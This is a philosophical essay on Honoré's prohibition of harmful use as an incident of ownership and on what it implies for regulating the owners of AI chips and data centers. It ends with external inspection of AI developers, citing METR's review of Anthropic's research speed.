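# Honoré's prohibition of harmful use and the ownership of AI compute

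## What Honoré said about ownership and harmful use

The prohibition of harmful use is a legal condition on ownership under which an owner may use a thing as he likes, except in ways that harm other people. The Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré listed it ninth among eleven standard features of ownership in his essay "Ownership" (1961), and property theorists have since disagreed about whether it belongs there. The disagreement matters for the governance of artificial intelligence because nearly all the machinery of AI has owners. Companies own the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house and power them, which together are usually called compute. When a government proposes to stop a company from doing something dangerous with its compute, the company can reply that the chips are its property. The strength of that reply depends on whether ownership included a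 right to such uses in the first place.

Most of the cases below concern training. A training run sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips process a large body of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model does well on the measure its developers chose.

### The essay and its list

Honoré grew up in South Africa, fought in the British Army and was severely wounded at El Alamein in 1942. He then taught at Oxford for more than half a century, and was Regius Professor of Civil Law from 1971 to 1988. Hodgson (2012) writes in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* that Honoré made his reputation with his work on ownership, legal causation and Roman law.

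In the 1961 essay, Honoré described what he called the "liberal" concept of full individual ownership, meaning the greatest interest in a thing that a mature legal system lets one person hold. He was not arguing that anyone ought to hold so much, or that every kind of property takes this form. His simplest example was an umbrella. He observed that legal systems that differ on a great deal else treat its owner in much the same way. The owner can use it, lend it, sell it and stop others from using it, but no system lets him poke his neighbor in the ribs with it.

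Honoré called the features he found "incidents" of ownership, a lawyer's word for the rights, duties and other legal consequences that normally come with a position. There are eleven:

1. The right to possess: sole physical control of the thing.
2. The right to use: personal use, for purposes the owner picks.
3. The right to manage: deciding who else may use the thing, and how.
4. The right to the income: the rents, fruits and profits it yields.
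5. The right to the capital: freedom to consume, waste or destroy it.
6. The right to security: protection against others taking the ownership away.
7. Transmissibility: the owner can pass his whole position on to someone else.
8. Absence of term: the ownership has no expiry date.
9. The prohibition of harmful use: the owner may not use the thing in ways that harm others.
10. Liability to execution: the owner can lose the thing to pay his debts.
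11. Residuary character: when a lesser interest such as a lease runs out, what the tenant held returns to the owner.

The list applies readily to a data center. A company that rents out its chips by the hour is managing them and earning income from them. If it borrowed money to buy the chips and cannot repay, its creditors may claim them under the tenth incident. When a customer's lease ends, full control returns to the company under the eleventh.

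Honoré's list is evidence of what ownership ordinarily looks like, but he did not offer it as a strict definition. Someone can lack an incident or two and still be an owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* compares the approach to Wittgenstein's "family resemblance," in which the members of a group share enough features for us to recognize them, though no single feature is common to all. It would therefore be a poor argument to say that the ninth incident, or any other, must be part of ownership by definition because it is on the list.

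### Four kinds of right in one chip

The word "right" does not always mean the same thing in that list. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four kinds of right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses a computer to illustrate property in Hohfeld's terms, and a single AI chip would work equally well.

Suppose a company owns a chip. It has a claim against you and everyone else, which means that each of you owes it a duty not to take or use the chip. The company also has a liberty to run programs on the chip. A liberty (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") is the absence of a duty, so the company wrongs no one by running them. It also has powers, which are abilities to change what people may and must do. It can end your duty not to use the chip by renting you time on it, and it can transfer its claim to a buyer by selling the chip. Finally,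 it has an immunity, because other people have no power to change its rights over the chip. You cannot sell the company's chip or give a friend permission to use it.

All four have limits. An owner has no liberty to use her computer as a weapon or to break into someone else's machine, and her immunity may give way when the state needs the computer as evidence in a criminal case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these limits as qualifications that set the boundaries of the property right without changing its basic structure.

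In Hohfeld's scheme, liberties and duties are opposites, so a company with a duty not to use a chip in a certain way has, by definition, no liberty to use it that way. Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, is such a duty. If it came with the chip at purchase, the company never had the liberty that the duty rules out, whereas a duty that a legislature creates later removes a liberty the company had.

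Claims and liberties can also exist without each other. Suppose the law forbids the company to train a certain model on its chip. The company loses a liberty but keeps its claim against everyone else, so you still may not touch the chip, and the company can still call the police if you try. So a company that speaks of its "right" to carry out a training run could mean that it has no duty to refrain, that other people have a duty not to interfere, or that the legislature lacks the ability to impose a duty to refrain. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. Thieves clearly must leave the chips alone, but we can't infer from this what the owner may train on them.

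### The ninth incident

Honoré's ninth incident of ownership puts a condition on the second and third, the liberties to use a thing and to manage it. In mature legal systems, he wrote, the law forbids uses harmful to other members of society. The condition does not limit possession or income, so an owner who breaks it is still the owner. Since management includes deciding who else may use the thing, the natural reading is that the condition also applies to an owner who lends or rents it out.

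Honoré gave everyday examples. A man may drive his car freely, but he may not run down his neighbor, flatten the neighbor's gate, or drive onto the neighbor's land when the neighbor objects. He may build what he likes on his own plot so long as the building does not collapse onto the plot next door. He may set off fireworks on Guy Fawkes night, but he must not set the neighbor's house alight. Honoré added that an owner may not drive uninsured. This last example concerns risk rather than actual harm, since an uninsured driver may get home without hurting anyone.

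*To Inspect and Make Safe* (Faraci and Jaworski 2014) distinguishes two readings of "harmful use". The narrow reading covers only acts like intentional stabbings, while the broad one covers any use that leads to harm, even if the owner only leaves the thing where it is. Faraci and Jaworski think it unclear whether Honoré meant this incident of ownership to explain when owners must pay for damage. But his own examples already go beyond the narrow reading, since they include a man who runs his neighbor down, quite possibly on purpose, and also a man whose building falls over, almost certainly without his intending it.

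Honoré conceded that people dispute what counts as harm and how much minor inconvenience neighbors must tolerate. This matters because owners can set other people back badly in ways that don't count as harmful use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who may close her steel factory for reasons of her own, even though closing it may have the gravest impact on her employees and the town. If making others worse off were enough to count as harmful use, the prohibition would cancel most of an owner's rights to use and manage property. Distinguishing Jennifer's closure from the collapsing building requires a further account of harm, which Honoré did not supply.

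Honoré claimed only that, whatever the disputes, one can always point, "at least for material objects", to abuses that a legal system will not allow. This means that some uses of any physical thing are forbidden, but not that every use with bad effects is. So anyone who wants to rely on the ninth incident against a particular training run must show that the run is one of these abuses.

The limiting phrase also matters for AI because a training run uses both material and immaterial things. Chips and data centers are material objects. Training data and finished weights are not, or at least what is valuable about them is not, since a copy serves as well as the original. Some theorists confine property to things one can physically possess, while others extend it to anything one person can transfer to another, including patents and company shares. Honoré's caution leaves open how far the ninth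 incident applies to property that can be transferred but not physically possessed. It is much easier to say what counts as using a car to harm someone than what counts as using a dataset to do so.

Honoré included the condition because he thought ownership without such limits would be "a destructive force." He considered these limits so familiar, and so plainly necessary to an orderly community, that people seldom think of them as incidents of ownership. His examples suggest a fuller argument. Nearly everyone harmed in them is another owner, with a gate, a plot or a house of his own. If every owner had an unconditional liberty to use his things, nobody's gate or house would be secure, and ownership would undermine the security it exists to provide. On this reading, the ninth incident protects ownership as much as it restricts it. But Honoré's general wording covers harm to other members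 of society, including people who own nothing, and an argument from the security of owners does not explain why those people should be protected too.

Honoré returned to the prohibition of harmful use in a later part of the essay, on social control. He claimed there that ownership has never been absolute, even in Rome and the United States at their most individualistic, and that the prohibition was one of the ordinary ways in which the law had expressed its social side. This modest historical claim counts against the view that owners once had complete freedom and that regulators have been reducing it ever since. We cannot learn from it where the limits lay for any particular kind of thing, let alone where they lie for a kind of thing that did not exist in 1961.

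Some later lists call the ninth incident a "duty to prevent harm." It is uncertain whether that wording comes from Honoré's own reprint of the essay in *Making Law Bind* (1987). The change would matter because an owner can comply with a prohibition by leaving the thing in a cupboard, whereas a duty to prevent harm may require him to inspect the wall, mend the brakes or lock up the fireworks. For the owner of a data center, it might mean finding out what customers are training or guarding the weights against theft. The 1961 wording does not clearly require any of this, although the case of the collapsing building suggests it.

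### Three theories of what an owner has

The theories developed around Honoré's list differ in how they treat the ninth incident. Bundle theory holds that property is whatever set of separate entitlements the law grants a person over a thing, with no fixed core. If the law adds or removes an entitlement, the person's property is the new set.

Full liberal ownership is the complete set of an owner's rights to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. Later theorists take this idea from Honoré's list but usually drop the ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use. Their reason, which the philosopher Jeremy Waldron stressed, is that the duty not to harm people binds everyone, not just owners.

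According to exclusion theory, the core of property is the right to keep others out. The owner's freedom to use the thing comes from the general freedom to do whatever no rule forbids, rather than from that right.

Honoré does not fit neatly among these. Bundle theorists found his list useful as a catalog of what a bundle might hold, but it was also awkward for them because it showed that property in ordinary movable things is much the same from one country to the next. Honoré himself remarked that the fashionable description of ownership as a bundle of rights would require dropping at least two items from the list. He presumably meant the ninth and tenth, the prohibition of harmful use and liability to execution, since these are burdens on the owner and it is hard to see how a bundle of rights could contain them.

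One answer is to include duties and liabilities in the bundle alongside the rights. Diaz-Granados Prieto (2023), in *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, argues that lawyers have combined Hohfeld and Honoré without working out how they fit together, and he thinks that working this out leads to the broader bundle. This is sensible and removes the oddity that bothered Honoré, but it shows only that a bundle can contain a duty not to harm. A bundle theorist must still look to the law of a particular place to learn whether it does, and how wide the duty is.

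Honoré's examples, such as a car or a firework, do their damage nearby and at once, by striking something, falling on it or burning it. A chip that trains a dangerous model stays in its rack, and any harm comes later and elsewhere, through what the model does or what people do with it. The question is whether owning chips, data centers and data ever included a liberty to run training that endangers other people, because only then would a ban take something from the owner.

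## A knife: whether the ban on harm belongs to ownership at all

Suppose Paul stabs Mary with a kitchen knife and tells the police that the knife belongs to him. Nobody would think this helps him, but property theorists disagree about why it doesn't. If Honoré was right to list the prohibition of harmful use among the incidents of ownership, Paul's ownership of the knife came with a condition, and he has broken it. On the rival view, his ownership is irrelevant because he had a duty not to stab people before he bought a knife.

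In a passage from *The Right to Private Property* (1988) that Faraci and Jaworski quote, Jeremy Waldron defended the rival view that bans on harming people are better regarded as "general background constraints on action" than as rules of property. Such constraints bind everyone, whether or not they own anything. The duty not to stab is one of them, because Paul would have wronged Mary just as seriously if he had borrowed the knife, stolen it or found it in a park. Faraci and Jaworski add that it would be bizarre to complain that Paul stabbed Mary and, what's more, did it with his own knife. If anything, it seems worse to have used hers.

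Waldron's account of ownership shows why he wanted the ban kept separate. In his 1985 article "What is Private Property?", he described the owner as the person whose decision society will uphold as final when people disagree about what to do with an object. Mary can accept that Paul owns the knife in this sense, and that he alone decides whether to sharpen it, sell it or throw it away, while still complaining about what he did to her.

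The objection proves that the duty is not unique to owners, but the duty can still be part of an owner's position, since a position can include duties that other people share. A lease may forbid the tenant to burn the building down. Passers-by must not burn it down either, but the clause still correctly states one of the tenant's duties. Waldron's charge is therefore best read as one of redundancy, and Honoré could have admitted some redundancy without much damage to his account, because he never offered his list as a definition. Still, a redundant entry can mislead. Someone who reads that owners must not stab people may wrongly infer that they have this duty because they are owners.

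### Rules for everyone and rules for owners

The Oxford lawyer J. W. Harris (2002), in *Reason or Mumbo Jumbo*, called such duties "property-independent prohibitions". They are bans on using things in certain ways, and they apply to everyone, whether or not they own the thing. He remarked that even the keenest defenders of private property do not claim that owning a mattock entitles someone to beat out a neighbor's brains with it.

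The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman thought lawyers should stop speaking of anyone as "owning" things, mainly because the law never gives a single person the right to use a thing in absolutely any way he pleases. Harris replied that he had never met anyone, lawyer or layman, who believed that it did. This seems right, so a regulator cannot show that an AI company does not really own its chips by pointing out that it may not use them to kill people. The company also cannot claim that the ban takes away part of its ownership, because nobody thought ownership included that right.

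Harris contrasted these universal bans with what he called property-limitation rules, which restrict what ownership would otherwise entitle someone to do. A law that forbids landowners to build or cut down trees without a permit presupposes that they would otherwise be free to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction in its entry on property. The rule that I may not kill someone with my gun is not strictly a property rule, whereas a zoning rule that stops the owner of a historic building from replacing it with a skyscraper imposes a collective decision on something she could otherwise have decided herself.

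The two rules differ in who would gain freedom if the legislature repealed them. Repealing the tree-felling rule would free only the landowner and the people he permits, since everyone else would still have to keep off his land. Repealing the law against killing would give everyone a new freedom, including people who own nothing.

Restrictions on AI training can take either form. A law that no one may train a model designed to help its users make nerve gas is a universal ban, although hardly anyone could break it except those who own or rent a great many chips. A law that the owner of any data center above a certain size must obtain a permit before using it for training is a property-limitation rule. Since the same training run could fall under both laws, we can't decide whether an owner has lost something of his own just by looking at whom the law addresses. We also have to ask whether he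 would have wronged anyone by going ahead.

Honoré replied to his critics in 2006, in a volume of essays in Harris's honor. By then Harris had worked out his distinction in detail, and Honoré used it against the claim that duties are not intrinsic to ownership. He pointed out that landowners owe duties, as landowners, to people who come onto their land. His main example was the law of nuisance, which protects people's enjoyment of their land against interference from neighbors. It forbids a landowner to emit smoke that spoils his neighbor's enjoyment, on the assumption that he would otherwise be free to emit it, which makes it a property-limitation rule by Harris's own test. Honoré suspected that nearly all societies, ancient and modern, have had such duties, and he thought an analysis of ownership that counts the privileges and leaves out the duties is "one-sided".

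Faraci and Jaworski were unpersuaded. They are attracted to the idea that ownership is a pure privilege, in which case an analysis that lists only privileges is one-sided because ownership itself is. They also argue that even if some duties do belong to ownership, the duty not to stab people with one's knife remains redundant. The second argument is much better, because it doesn't depend on accepting a disputed picture of ownership. Honoré's reply establishes that some duties fall on owners as owners, but it doesn't show that the duty not to stab people belongs under the ninth incident.

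His example is also a problem for anyone who hopes to use the ninth incident against AI companies. They would argue that the owner was never free to do harm with his chips. But nuisance counts as a rule of property only because, without it, the owner would have been free to emit smoke. If the ban on harmful training resembles nuisance law, it seems to follow that ownership included the freedom to do such training until a rule took it away.

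But an owner who would have been free without a rule may never have had that freedom. Someone who buys land today buys it subject to nuisance law, so he was never free to fill his neighbours' homes with smoke. Someone who bought land last year loses a freedom he had if a new rule this year restricts tree-felling. Timing therefore matters for property-limitation rules, as it does for any other duty on an owner.

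Another drawback of using nuisance law as a model for dangerous training is that it protects too few people. Harris described a 1997 House of Lords case in which residents complained about disruption from the Canary Wharf development in London's Docklands. The majority held that only owners could complain of a nuisance, so owners' spouses and lodgers had no standing, even though they lived in the same houses. The people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt will seldom own anything near the data center. Like Mary, they are protected by a duty owed to them as people. Waldron's background constraint therefore protects them better than nuisance law, Honoré's best example of an owner's duty.

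### What an owner has to begin with

Suppose a company director says, "These are my chips, so I may train what I like." None of the main theories of ownership supports this argument as it stands, but where it fails depends on the theory, and so do the replies open to the director.

A bundle theorist would ask the director which law he has in mind, because the law determines whether his bundle includes a harmful use, and he can't establish that it does by calling the compute "my" compute. If no rule forbids the training run, he is at liberty to carry it out. If the legislature later forbids it, his bundle shrinks. The director therefore loses his argument, but his opponents can't reply that ownership by its nature never included dangerous training, because bundle theorists deny that ownership has a nature of that kind.

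The case for bundle theory is also stronger for some of an AI company's assets than for others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for the theory is the enormous variety of property in law, which includes airwaves, brand names, fishing rights and company shares. Some theorists also support it because they fear that a fixed and generous idea of ownership would obstruct taxes and environmental rules. The argument from variety is weakest for ordinary movable objects like chips, because legal systems largely agree about their ownership. It is stronger for a licensed dataset, where it is much more plausible that we must read the particular law or contract to learn what rights anyone has.

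Defenders of full liberal ownership give the director a stronger initial case because they count use among an owner's rights, so he does not need a statute permitting each training run. But they dropped the ninth incident only because they trace the ban on harm to a duty everyone already has. This duty is "prior" in that it determines which acts are open to anyone before ownership is considered. The director may therefore train what he likes only in the sense that a car owner may drive where he likes, within limits that apply to everyone.

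The talk *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free* contains a strict version of this view, the "no-new-reasons" conception of ownership. If I own a pen, everyone else has a new reason to ask before using it, but I gain no new reasons. I may do as I please with it within the limits that bind people generally. The talk recommends another word for someone who has special duties toward a thing he holds. Suppose Quincy has the original US Constitution and wants to throw darts at it. If we think he is obliged to preserve it for the sake of others, we should call him its steward. On this view, ownership adds no special duties, but the owner keeps the duties he already had, so the director gains no permission to endanger people.

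In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick treated a property right as a right to choose among options that other people's rights have already limited. His property right in his knife, for example, lets him leave it wherever he likes, "but not in your chest". On this account, he never had the option of leaving it there, so you take nothing from him by forbidding it.

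The limits come from Nozick's general theory of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought each person has moral claims against certain kinds of treatment, and that these claims hold even when violating them would be better for society as a whole. People may do anything that does not violate someone's claims. They can also waive their own claims, as boxers do when they agree to a match.

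This is awkward for both the director and the government. The director cannot justify a few deaths by pointing to the many diseases his model will cure, because the people who would die have not agreed to it and their claims do not give way to the benefits of others. The government cannot forbid the run merely because society would be better off without it. It has to show that the run would violate somebody's rights. This is easy to show for a stabbing but much harder for a training run that may well hurt nobody, because Nozick then has to explain when a mere risk violates a right.

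Exclusion theorists start instead with other people's duties. According to Lametti's *Property and (Perhaps) Justice* (1998), James Penner characterized property by a general duty of non-interference: everyone must leave alone the things that are not theirs. Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith defend related views. On such a theory, the director has no right to any particular use of his chips. He is free to train a model only in the sense that nothing forbids it, just as he is free to whistle.

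The exclusion theorist holds that the freedom to use a thing does not come from owning it, but can still explain why the director is free to use his chips and strangers are not. Strangers have a duty to keep off the chips, and the director, as their owner, is exempt from that duty but from no other. In the same way, owning the knife releases Paul from a duty to leave that knife alone, but not from any duty to Mary. This seems to me the clearest explanation of why the receipt does not help him, and we can accept it without accepting that exclusion is the whole of property.

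There are reasons to doubt that ownership is only a right to exclude others. Dorfman (2010), in *Private Ownership*, objects that this account explains possession but not ownership, because the law also protects people who possess things they don't own. For example, a customer with exclusive use of a rack of servers can keep others away from it much as an owner can. Dorfman proposes that ownership is instead a special authority to change what other people are entitled to do with the thing, for example by selling it to them. This better explains what sets an owner apart from a mere possessor, but it would not help the director either, because authority over who may use the chips does not include authority over the safety of people who have no wish to use them.

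Richard Epstein, a leading American advocate of strong property rights, raises an objection that is more worrying for those who regulate AI. In *Weak and Strong Conceptions of Property*, Epstein (2006) calls a conception weak if it protects possession and exclusion more than use and sale, and strong if it protects them all equally. He thinks the weak conception leaves too much room for government discretion. His concern is understandable. If use were no part of property, a state could forbid every use of a chip and still maintain that the director's property was intact because he could keep others away from it.

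The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on property sensibly suggests that if public agencies control too many of the decisions about a thing, we become inclined to say that it is really under collective control and that the "owner" is looking after it on society's behalf. A ban on one kind of training run falls far short of that, since the director can still use his chips for weather forecasting, drug design or training other models. But the objection shows that an exclusion theorist needs some account of how many uses a government can ban before little worth calling ownership remains.

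By Harris's account, even Epstein accepts that nuisance law restricts uses that harm other owners, so he does not give the director what he wants. Epstein thinks that regulation which copies nuisance law compensates owners automatically, because each loses the freedom to harm the others and gains protection from being harmed by them. That reasoning works well for neighbors with chimneys, but less well where a few companies have the dangerous equipment and nearly everyone else bears the danger, since those companies would give up much more freedom than most people could give up in return. Their duty not to harm the public would need a basis other than an exchange among owners, and the obvious candidate is the plain duty that Paul owed to Mary.

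### An owner who means harm

Background constraints and zoning rules do not catch every objectionable use of property. Berman (2014), in *Abuse of Property Right Without Political Foundations*, imagines that Oliver puts up a large sculpture on the edge of his land to block the light to Teresa's plot next door. The sculpture complies with the zoning rules. Common law courts usually side with Oliver, because they do not ask why an owner uses his property a certain way.

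The legal theorist Larissa Katz thinks this is a poor statement of the law and an unattractive rule. In "Spite and Extortion" (2013), she argued that an owner abuses her right if she makes an otherwise permitted decision about a thing solely to harm someone, whether for its own sake or as leverage. Katz derived this limit from the purpose of ownership. An owner's decision about a thing binds the rest of us, and that needs a justification. But if nobody could make such decisions, nobody could use anything, so we authorize owners to decide what would be a worthwhile use of the thing. An owner who acts only to hurt her neighbor is not deciding that question, so she exceeds her authority.

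If Katz is right, something like Honoré's ninth incident does belong to ownership, and for a better reason than Honoré gave. The limit would come from the purpose of ownership, so Waldron could not dismiss it as a general duty that applies to owners along with everyone else.

Berman accepts that owners should not use their property to harm others, but he denies that Katz's theory of ownership explains why. His main objection is that the theory forbids too much. In one example, Oswald is about to paint his house yellow when his neighbor Ned, whom he hates, mentions how attractive it would look in yellow, so Oswald paints it green. In another, Oscar locks a vase he enjoys in a closet because a drunken friend dared him to. Neither man harms anyone, and neither acts on a judgment about what use of his property would be worthwhile. On Katz's theory both have exceeded their authority as owners,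 which is hard to believe. Berman adds that people can usually agree that many uses of a thing are worthwhile, but an owner still has to choose among them and may have no objective way to rank them.

His simpler explanation is that knowingly harming someone is wrong, other things being equal, and that the law lets this general moral principle help determine how far legal rights extend. He finds the same concern with people's reasons outside property law. You may tell my wife about my affair, but if you offer to keep quiet for $10,000, you have committed blackmail. If an owner's bad reasons matter for the same sort of reason that a blackmailer's do, we should not expect the nature of ownership to explain why they matter.

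Berman seems to have the better of this exchange, and his answer to Katz matters a great deal for the case of the knife. Katz worried that a limit from outside property would create a paradox, since an owner would have a right to do something impermissible. Berman answers that a general principle can help fix where the property right stops. If so, the owner never had a right to do the harmful thing. The owner can therefore lack the liberty from the start even if the ninth incident is not part of ownership. Honoré and Waldron can both say that Paul never had a liberty to stab Mary, although only Honoré would look for the reason in a list of what comes with owning a knife.

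For the director, much depends on which bad reasons count. If he trains a model to shut down hospital computers until the hospitals pay, he is using his chips for leverage, which Katz's principle forbids. But most developers of risky models do not want to harm anyone. They accept some danger in order to get a capable model, and Katz's principle does not apply to them because that is a good reason to use the chips. A principle against *knowingly* causing harm would cover more cases, but Berman is not sure that property law should adopt it, because part of the value of property is that it gives people an unusually secure area of freedom. Even that principle would not cover a developer who thinks there is a small chance of disaster, since he does not know that he will cause harm, so a ban on what he is doing has to be based on the danger, whatever his reasons.

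### Whether the dispute is only about words

The theorists may seem to disagree only about a label. Honoré gives Paul a wide liberty to use his knife and then subtracts the harmful uses, while Nozick gives him the narrower liberty from the start, so Paul is left with the same permitted uses. Harris's gloss on ordinary talk of ownership makes the gap look even smaller. He says an owner can do what he likes with a thing, "property-independent prohibitions always excepted", and subject to any property-limitation rules. Anyone who accepts that gloss will agree with Honoré about whether Paul may stab someone in any given case.

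In a stabbing, neither guilt nor sentence depends on whether the ban on harm is an incident of ownership or a background constraint. But suppose a legislature forbids all training runs above a certain size, and the director's next run would probably have hurt no one. He had no earlier duty to refrain from it. Theorists disagree about what he has lost. A defender of full liberal ownership will say he has lost part of his ownership, because he was entitled to choose a use that wronged nobody. An exclusion theorist will say he has lost some of his general freedom but none of his property. A bundle theorist will say he has lost one entitlement, provided the law had given it to him. These answers matter where a constitution protects property more strongly than general freedom, though whether a court would order the government to compensate him is a further legal question.

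The theories also differ over who has to justify what. Paul can't demand that Mary explain why he should not have stabbed her. But an owner can fairly ask a government why it is stopping him from cutting down his trees, and if use is part of ownership, he can ask *as the owner*. On exclusion theory, the director may still ask why the government is forbidding his training run, but his standing to ask comes from the freedom everyone has, so a graduate student who wanted to do the same thing on borrowed chips could ask with equal right. The ban may cost the director more because he paid a billion dollars for the hardware. That is a reason to take care over the ban, but it does not give him a stronger claim to endanger people than the student has.

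Finally, it matters who bears the duty. If the ban on harmful training applied only to owners, a company could escape it by renting its chips, and a thief could escape it by stealing them. This is absurd, so at least part of the ban must be a background constraint that binds whoever carries out the training. But a duty on everyone who uses a thing to do harm may not cover an owner who does nothing. If a passing truck shakes Paul's knife off a shelf and it falls on Mary, he has not stabbed her, but we may hold him responsible because the knife was his.

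## A boulder and a bomb: dangers that only the owner may inspect

When the truck shakes Paul's knife off its shelf and onto Mary, how much we blame him depends on how near the edge the knife lay and how often trucks go past. It seems to matter less who put it there. Faraci and Jaworski think Paul might still be responsible even if a guest left it there, presumably because an owner is supposed to make sure his knife isn't lying somewhere dangerous.

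This case suits Honoré better than the stabbing did. Waldron objected that the ban on harm binds everyone, but nobody else had a duty to check Paul's shelf. We could therefore read the ninth incident broadly, so that even leaving a knife on a shelf can be a harmful use. Faraci and Jaworski rejected this reading because saying that the duty is part of ownership doesn't answer a skeptic who denies that owners have it. They also doubted that anyone could define "harmful use" to fit all and only the cases in which we hold owners responsible.

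If a branch of your tree falls on your neighbor's car and you refuse to pay, you seem to act wrongly as well as illegally. But in *Bodine v. Enterprise High School*, a student fell through his school's skylight while trying to steal a floodlight, lost the use of his limbs and sued. The case ended in a settlement, and most people thought it was wrong to hold the school liable, even though it owned its skylight just as you own your tree. So owners can't be responsible for all the harm their property causes, but their liability also seems to be more than a legal convention.

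### One ground of duty or two

In a 1999 passage quoted by Faraci and Jaworski, Honoré gave two grounds on which someone may have a duty to prevent harm. The first is that he has done, or proposes to do, something that creates or increases a risk to others. The second is that he holds a position that calls for action, such as parent, employer or owner, even if he did not create the danger. For example, a landowner who finds a fire on his premises should take steps to put it out even though he did not start it.

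Faraci and Jaworski think that an owner's duty under the second ground is an instance of the first. In their example, John pours a chemical into an unowned lake to study its effect on fish, knowing that it is poisonous to humans. Bill stops at a lake for a drink, tests the water and finds it tainted. Both ought to warn the neighbors, but if someone falls ill we will be quicker to blame John, because he made the water dangerous and Bill only found out about it. Faraci and Jaworski infer that whoever creates or adds to a danger has a general duty to compensate for the risk as best he can.

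Patricia's case is harder. She stands on a bridge over a canyon and sees a boulder teetering on each cliff, with a person walking below each one, too far away to hear a warning. She owns the eastern boulder, and the western one is on public land. She has reason to stop both if she can. But if both fall, Faraci and Jaworski hold her more responsible for the death on the east side, even though she may never have touched either boulder. If the duty comes from increasing a risk, they need to explain how she increased the risk from the eastern boulder.

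Their explanation uses a bomb that anyone can disarm by pressing a button, until someone surrounds it with a force field that keeps people out but will not contain the blast. If the bomb then kills someone, whoever put up the force field is partly responsible, even if he neither built nor armed the bomb. Ownership resembles the force field because it makes it wrong for other people to touch the thing without permission. Anyone, including the walker, could have climbed up the day before to check the western boulder, but only Patricia was morally free to check the eastern one. Since her ownership leaves others unable to protect themselves, she acquires a duty to inspect the boulder and make it safe.

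On this account, the duty follows from ownership but is not part of it. Faraci and Jaworski draw a comparison with parenthood. Parents usually have special duties to their children, but they can lose those duties by giving a child up for adoption, even though they remain the biological parents. The duties come from guardianship, which normally accompanies parenthood. Likewise, an owner's duty of care comes from the increase in risk that normally accompanies ownership.

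The argument is attractive partly because it assumes only one thing about property, that the owner of a boulder or a chip may ordinarily keep other people away from it. Bundle theorists, exclusion theorists and defenders of full liberal ownership can all accept this, even though they disagree about whether ownership includes a freedom to use things. An owner who relies on this right to refuse an inspection has already accepted the argument's main premise.

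The doubtful step is the claim that ownership increases risk. Faraci and Jaworski compare Patricia's boulder with one that anybody may check, but often nobody checks such a boulder. If Patricia is at all careful, the walker might well be safer under hers. The comparison is even stranger for manufactured things, since a company's chips were never unowned and open for the public to examine. The talk *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free* contains an earlier version of the argument, with a water heater that strangers may not come in to check. It also includes the concession that, strictly speaking, ownership increases *uncertainty*, and that whether this amounts to more risk depends on one's theory of risk.

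A weaker version of the argument still holds. Regardless of how ownership affects the total risk, it removes a safeguard by taking away other people's freedom to inspect the danger for themselves. It is reasonable to expect the owner to replace that safeguard.

### When ownership makes people safer

Suppose the bomb behind the force field starts out disarmed. The field stops passers-by from arming it, so it seems to protect them. Faraci and Jaworski accept this and think it supports their view. They distinguish external harms, which a thing can cause even when everyone respects the owner's rights, from internal harms, which it can cause only when someone violates those rights. Ownership typically makes external harms more likely and internal harms less likely. I am responsible if my bomb explodes as you walk past my house, but not if you break in and set it off by playing with it. The same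 distinction explains why you should pay for the car that your branch hit, while the school seems blameless for the thief's fall.

American states differ on what landowners owe trespassers. Faraci and Jaworski count twenty-four states that keep the traditional rule, under which a landowner does not always owe trespassers the care he owes guests and customers. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court replaced those categories with a single duty of reasonable care, after a guest hurt himself on a faucet his host knew was dangerous. California's legislature later protected landowners from claims by people injured while committing certain felonies on their land. Faraci and Jaworski take no position on what the law should be, since their claim is about moral responsibility.

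They also don't specify what the duty involves, except that it grows with the danger. A thousand firecrackers require less care in a shed on a forty-acre farm than in a downtown apartment building, and a vial of H1N1 flu virus requires more care than a bottle of bleach.

If keeping people out can endanger them, Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, might apply even to landlords. Ti (2022), in *Of landlords and tenants*, used it to defend Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, which stopped landlords from evicting business tenants who had not paid their rent. The usual defense of that law is practical, but Ti argues that the prohibition also justifies it within property theory and offers an ethical guide to when statutes may interfere with property rights.

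This requires modifying the ninth incident to cover an owner who increases the risk to others by excluding them. A landlord who takes back a shop has not used it to injure anyone. The modification is risky for anyone who values ownership, because nearly every exercise of the right to exclude leaves somebody worse off. Jennifer's closure of her steel factory would be hard to distinguish from an eviction. Faraci and Jaworski's version is easier to limit, since it applies only where the thing itself is dangerous and leaves the owner free to exclude people as long as she deals with the danger.

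### A data center closed to outsiders

When a company keeps a dangerous model in its data center, property law forbids outsiders to enter, guards and encryption stop those who try anyway, and trade secrecy prevents everyone else from learning what goes on inside. The force field in the argument stood for a purely moral barrier, but here much of the barrier is also physical.

The company also resembles John more than Patricia, because it trained its model, whereas Patricia found the boulder already teetering on a cliff. If the model is dangerous, Honoré's first ground already gives the company a duty of care, whoever owns the chips. The force field adds the complaint that the company has prevented other people from examining the danger it created.

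Anyone could press the red button, but hardly anyone could tell whether a model is safe, even with access to its weights. This difference favors the company, because its locks take very little away from most of us. The locks still matter because some outsiders can judge a model's safety. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models. Its work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test of what inspection can achieve.

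METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They also saw internal figures on training compute, results for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

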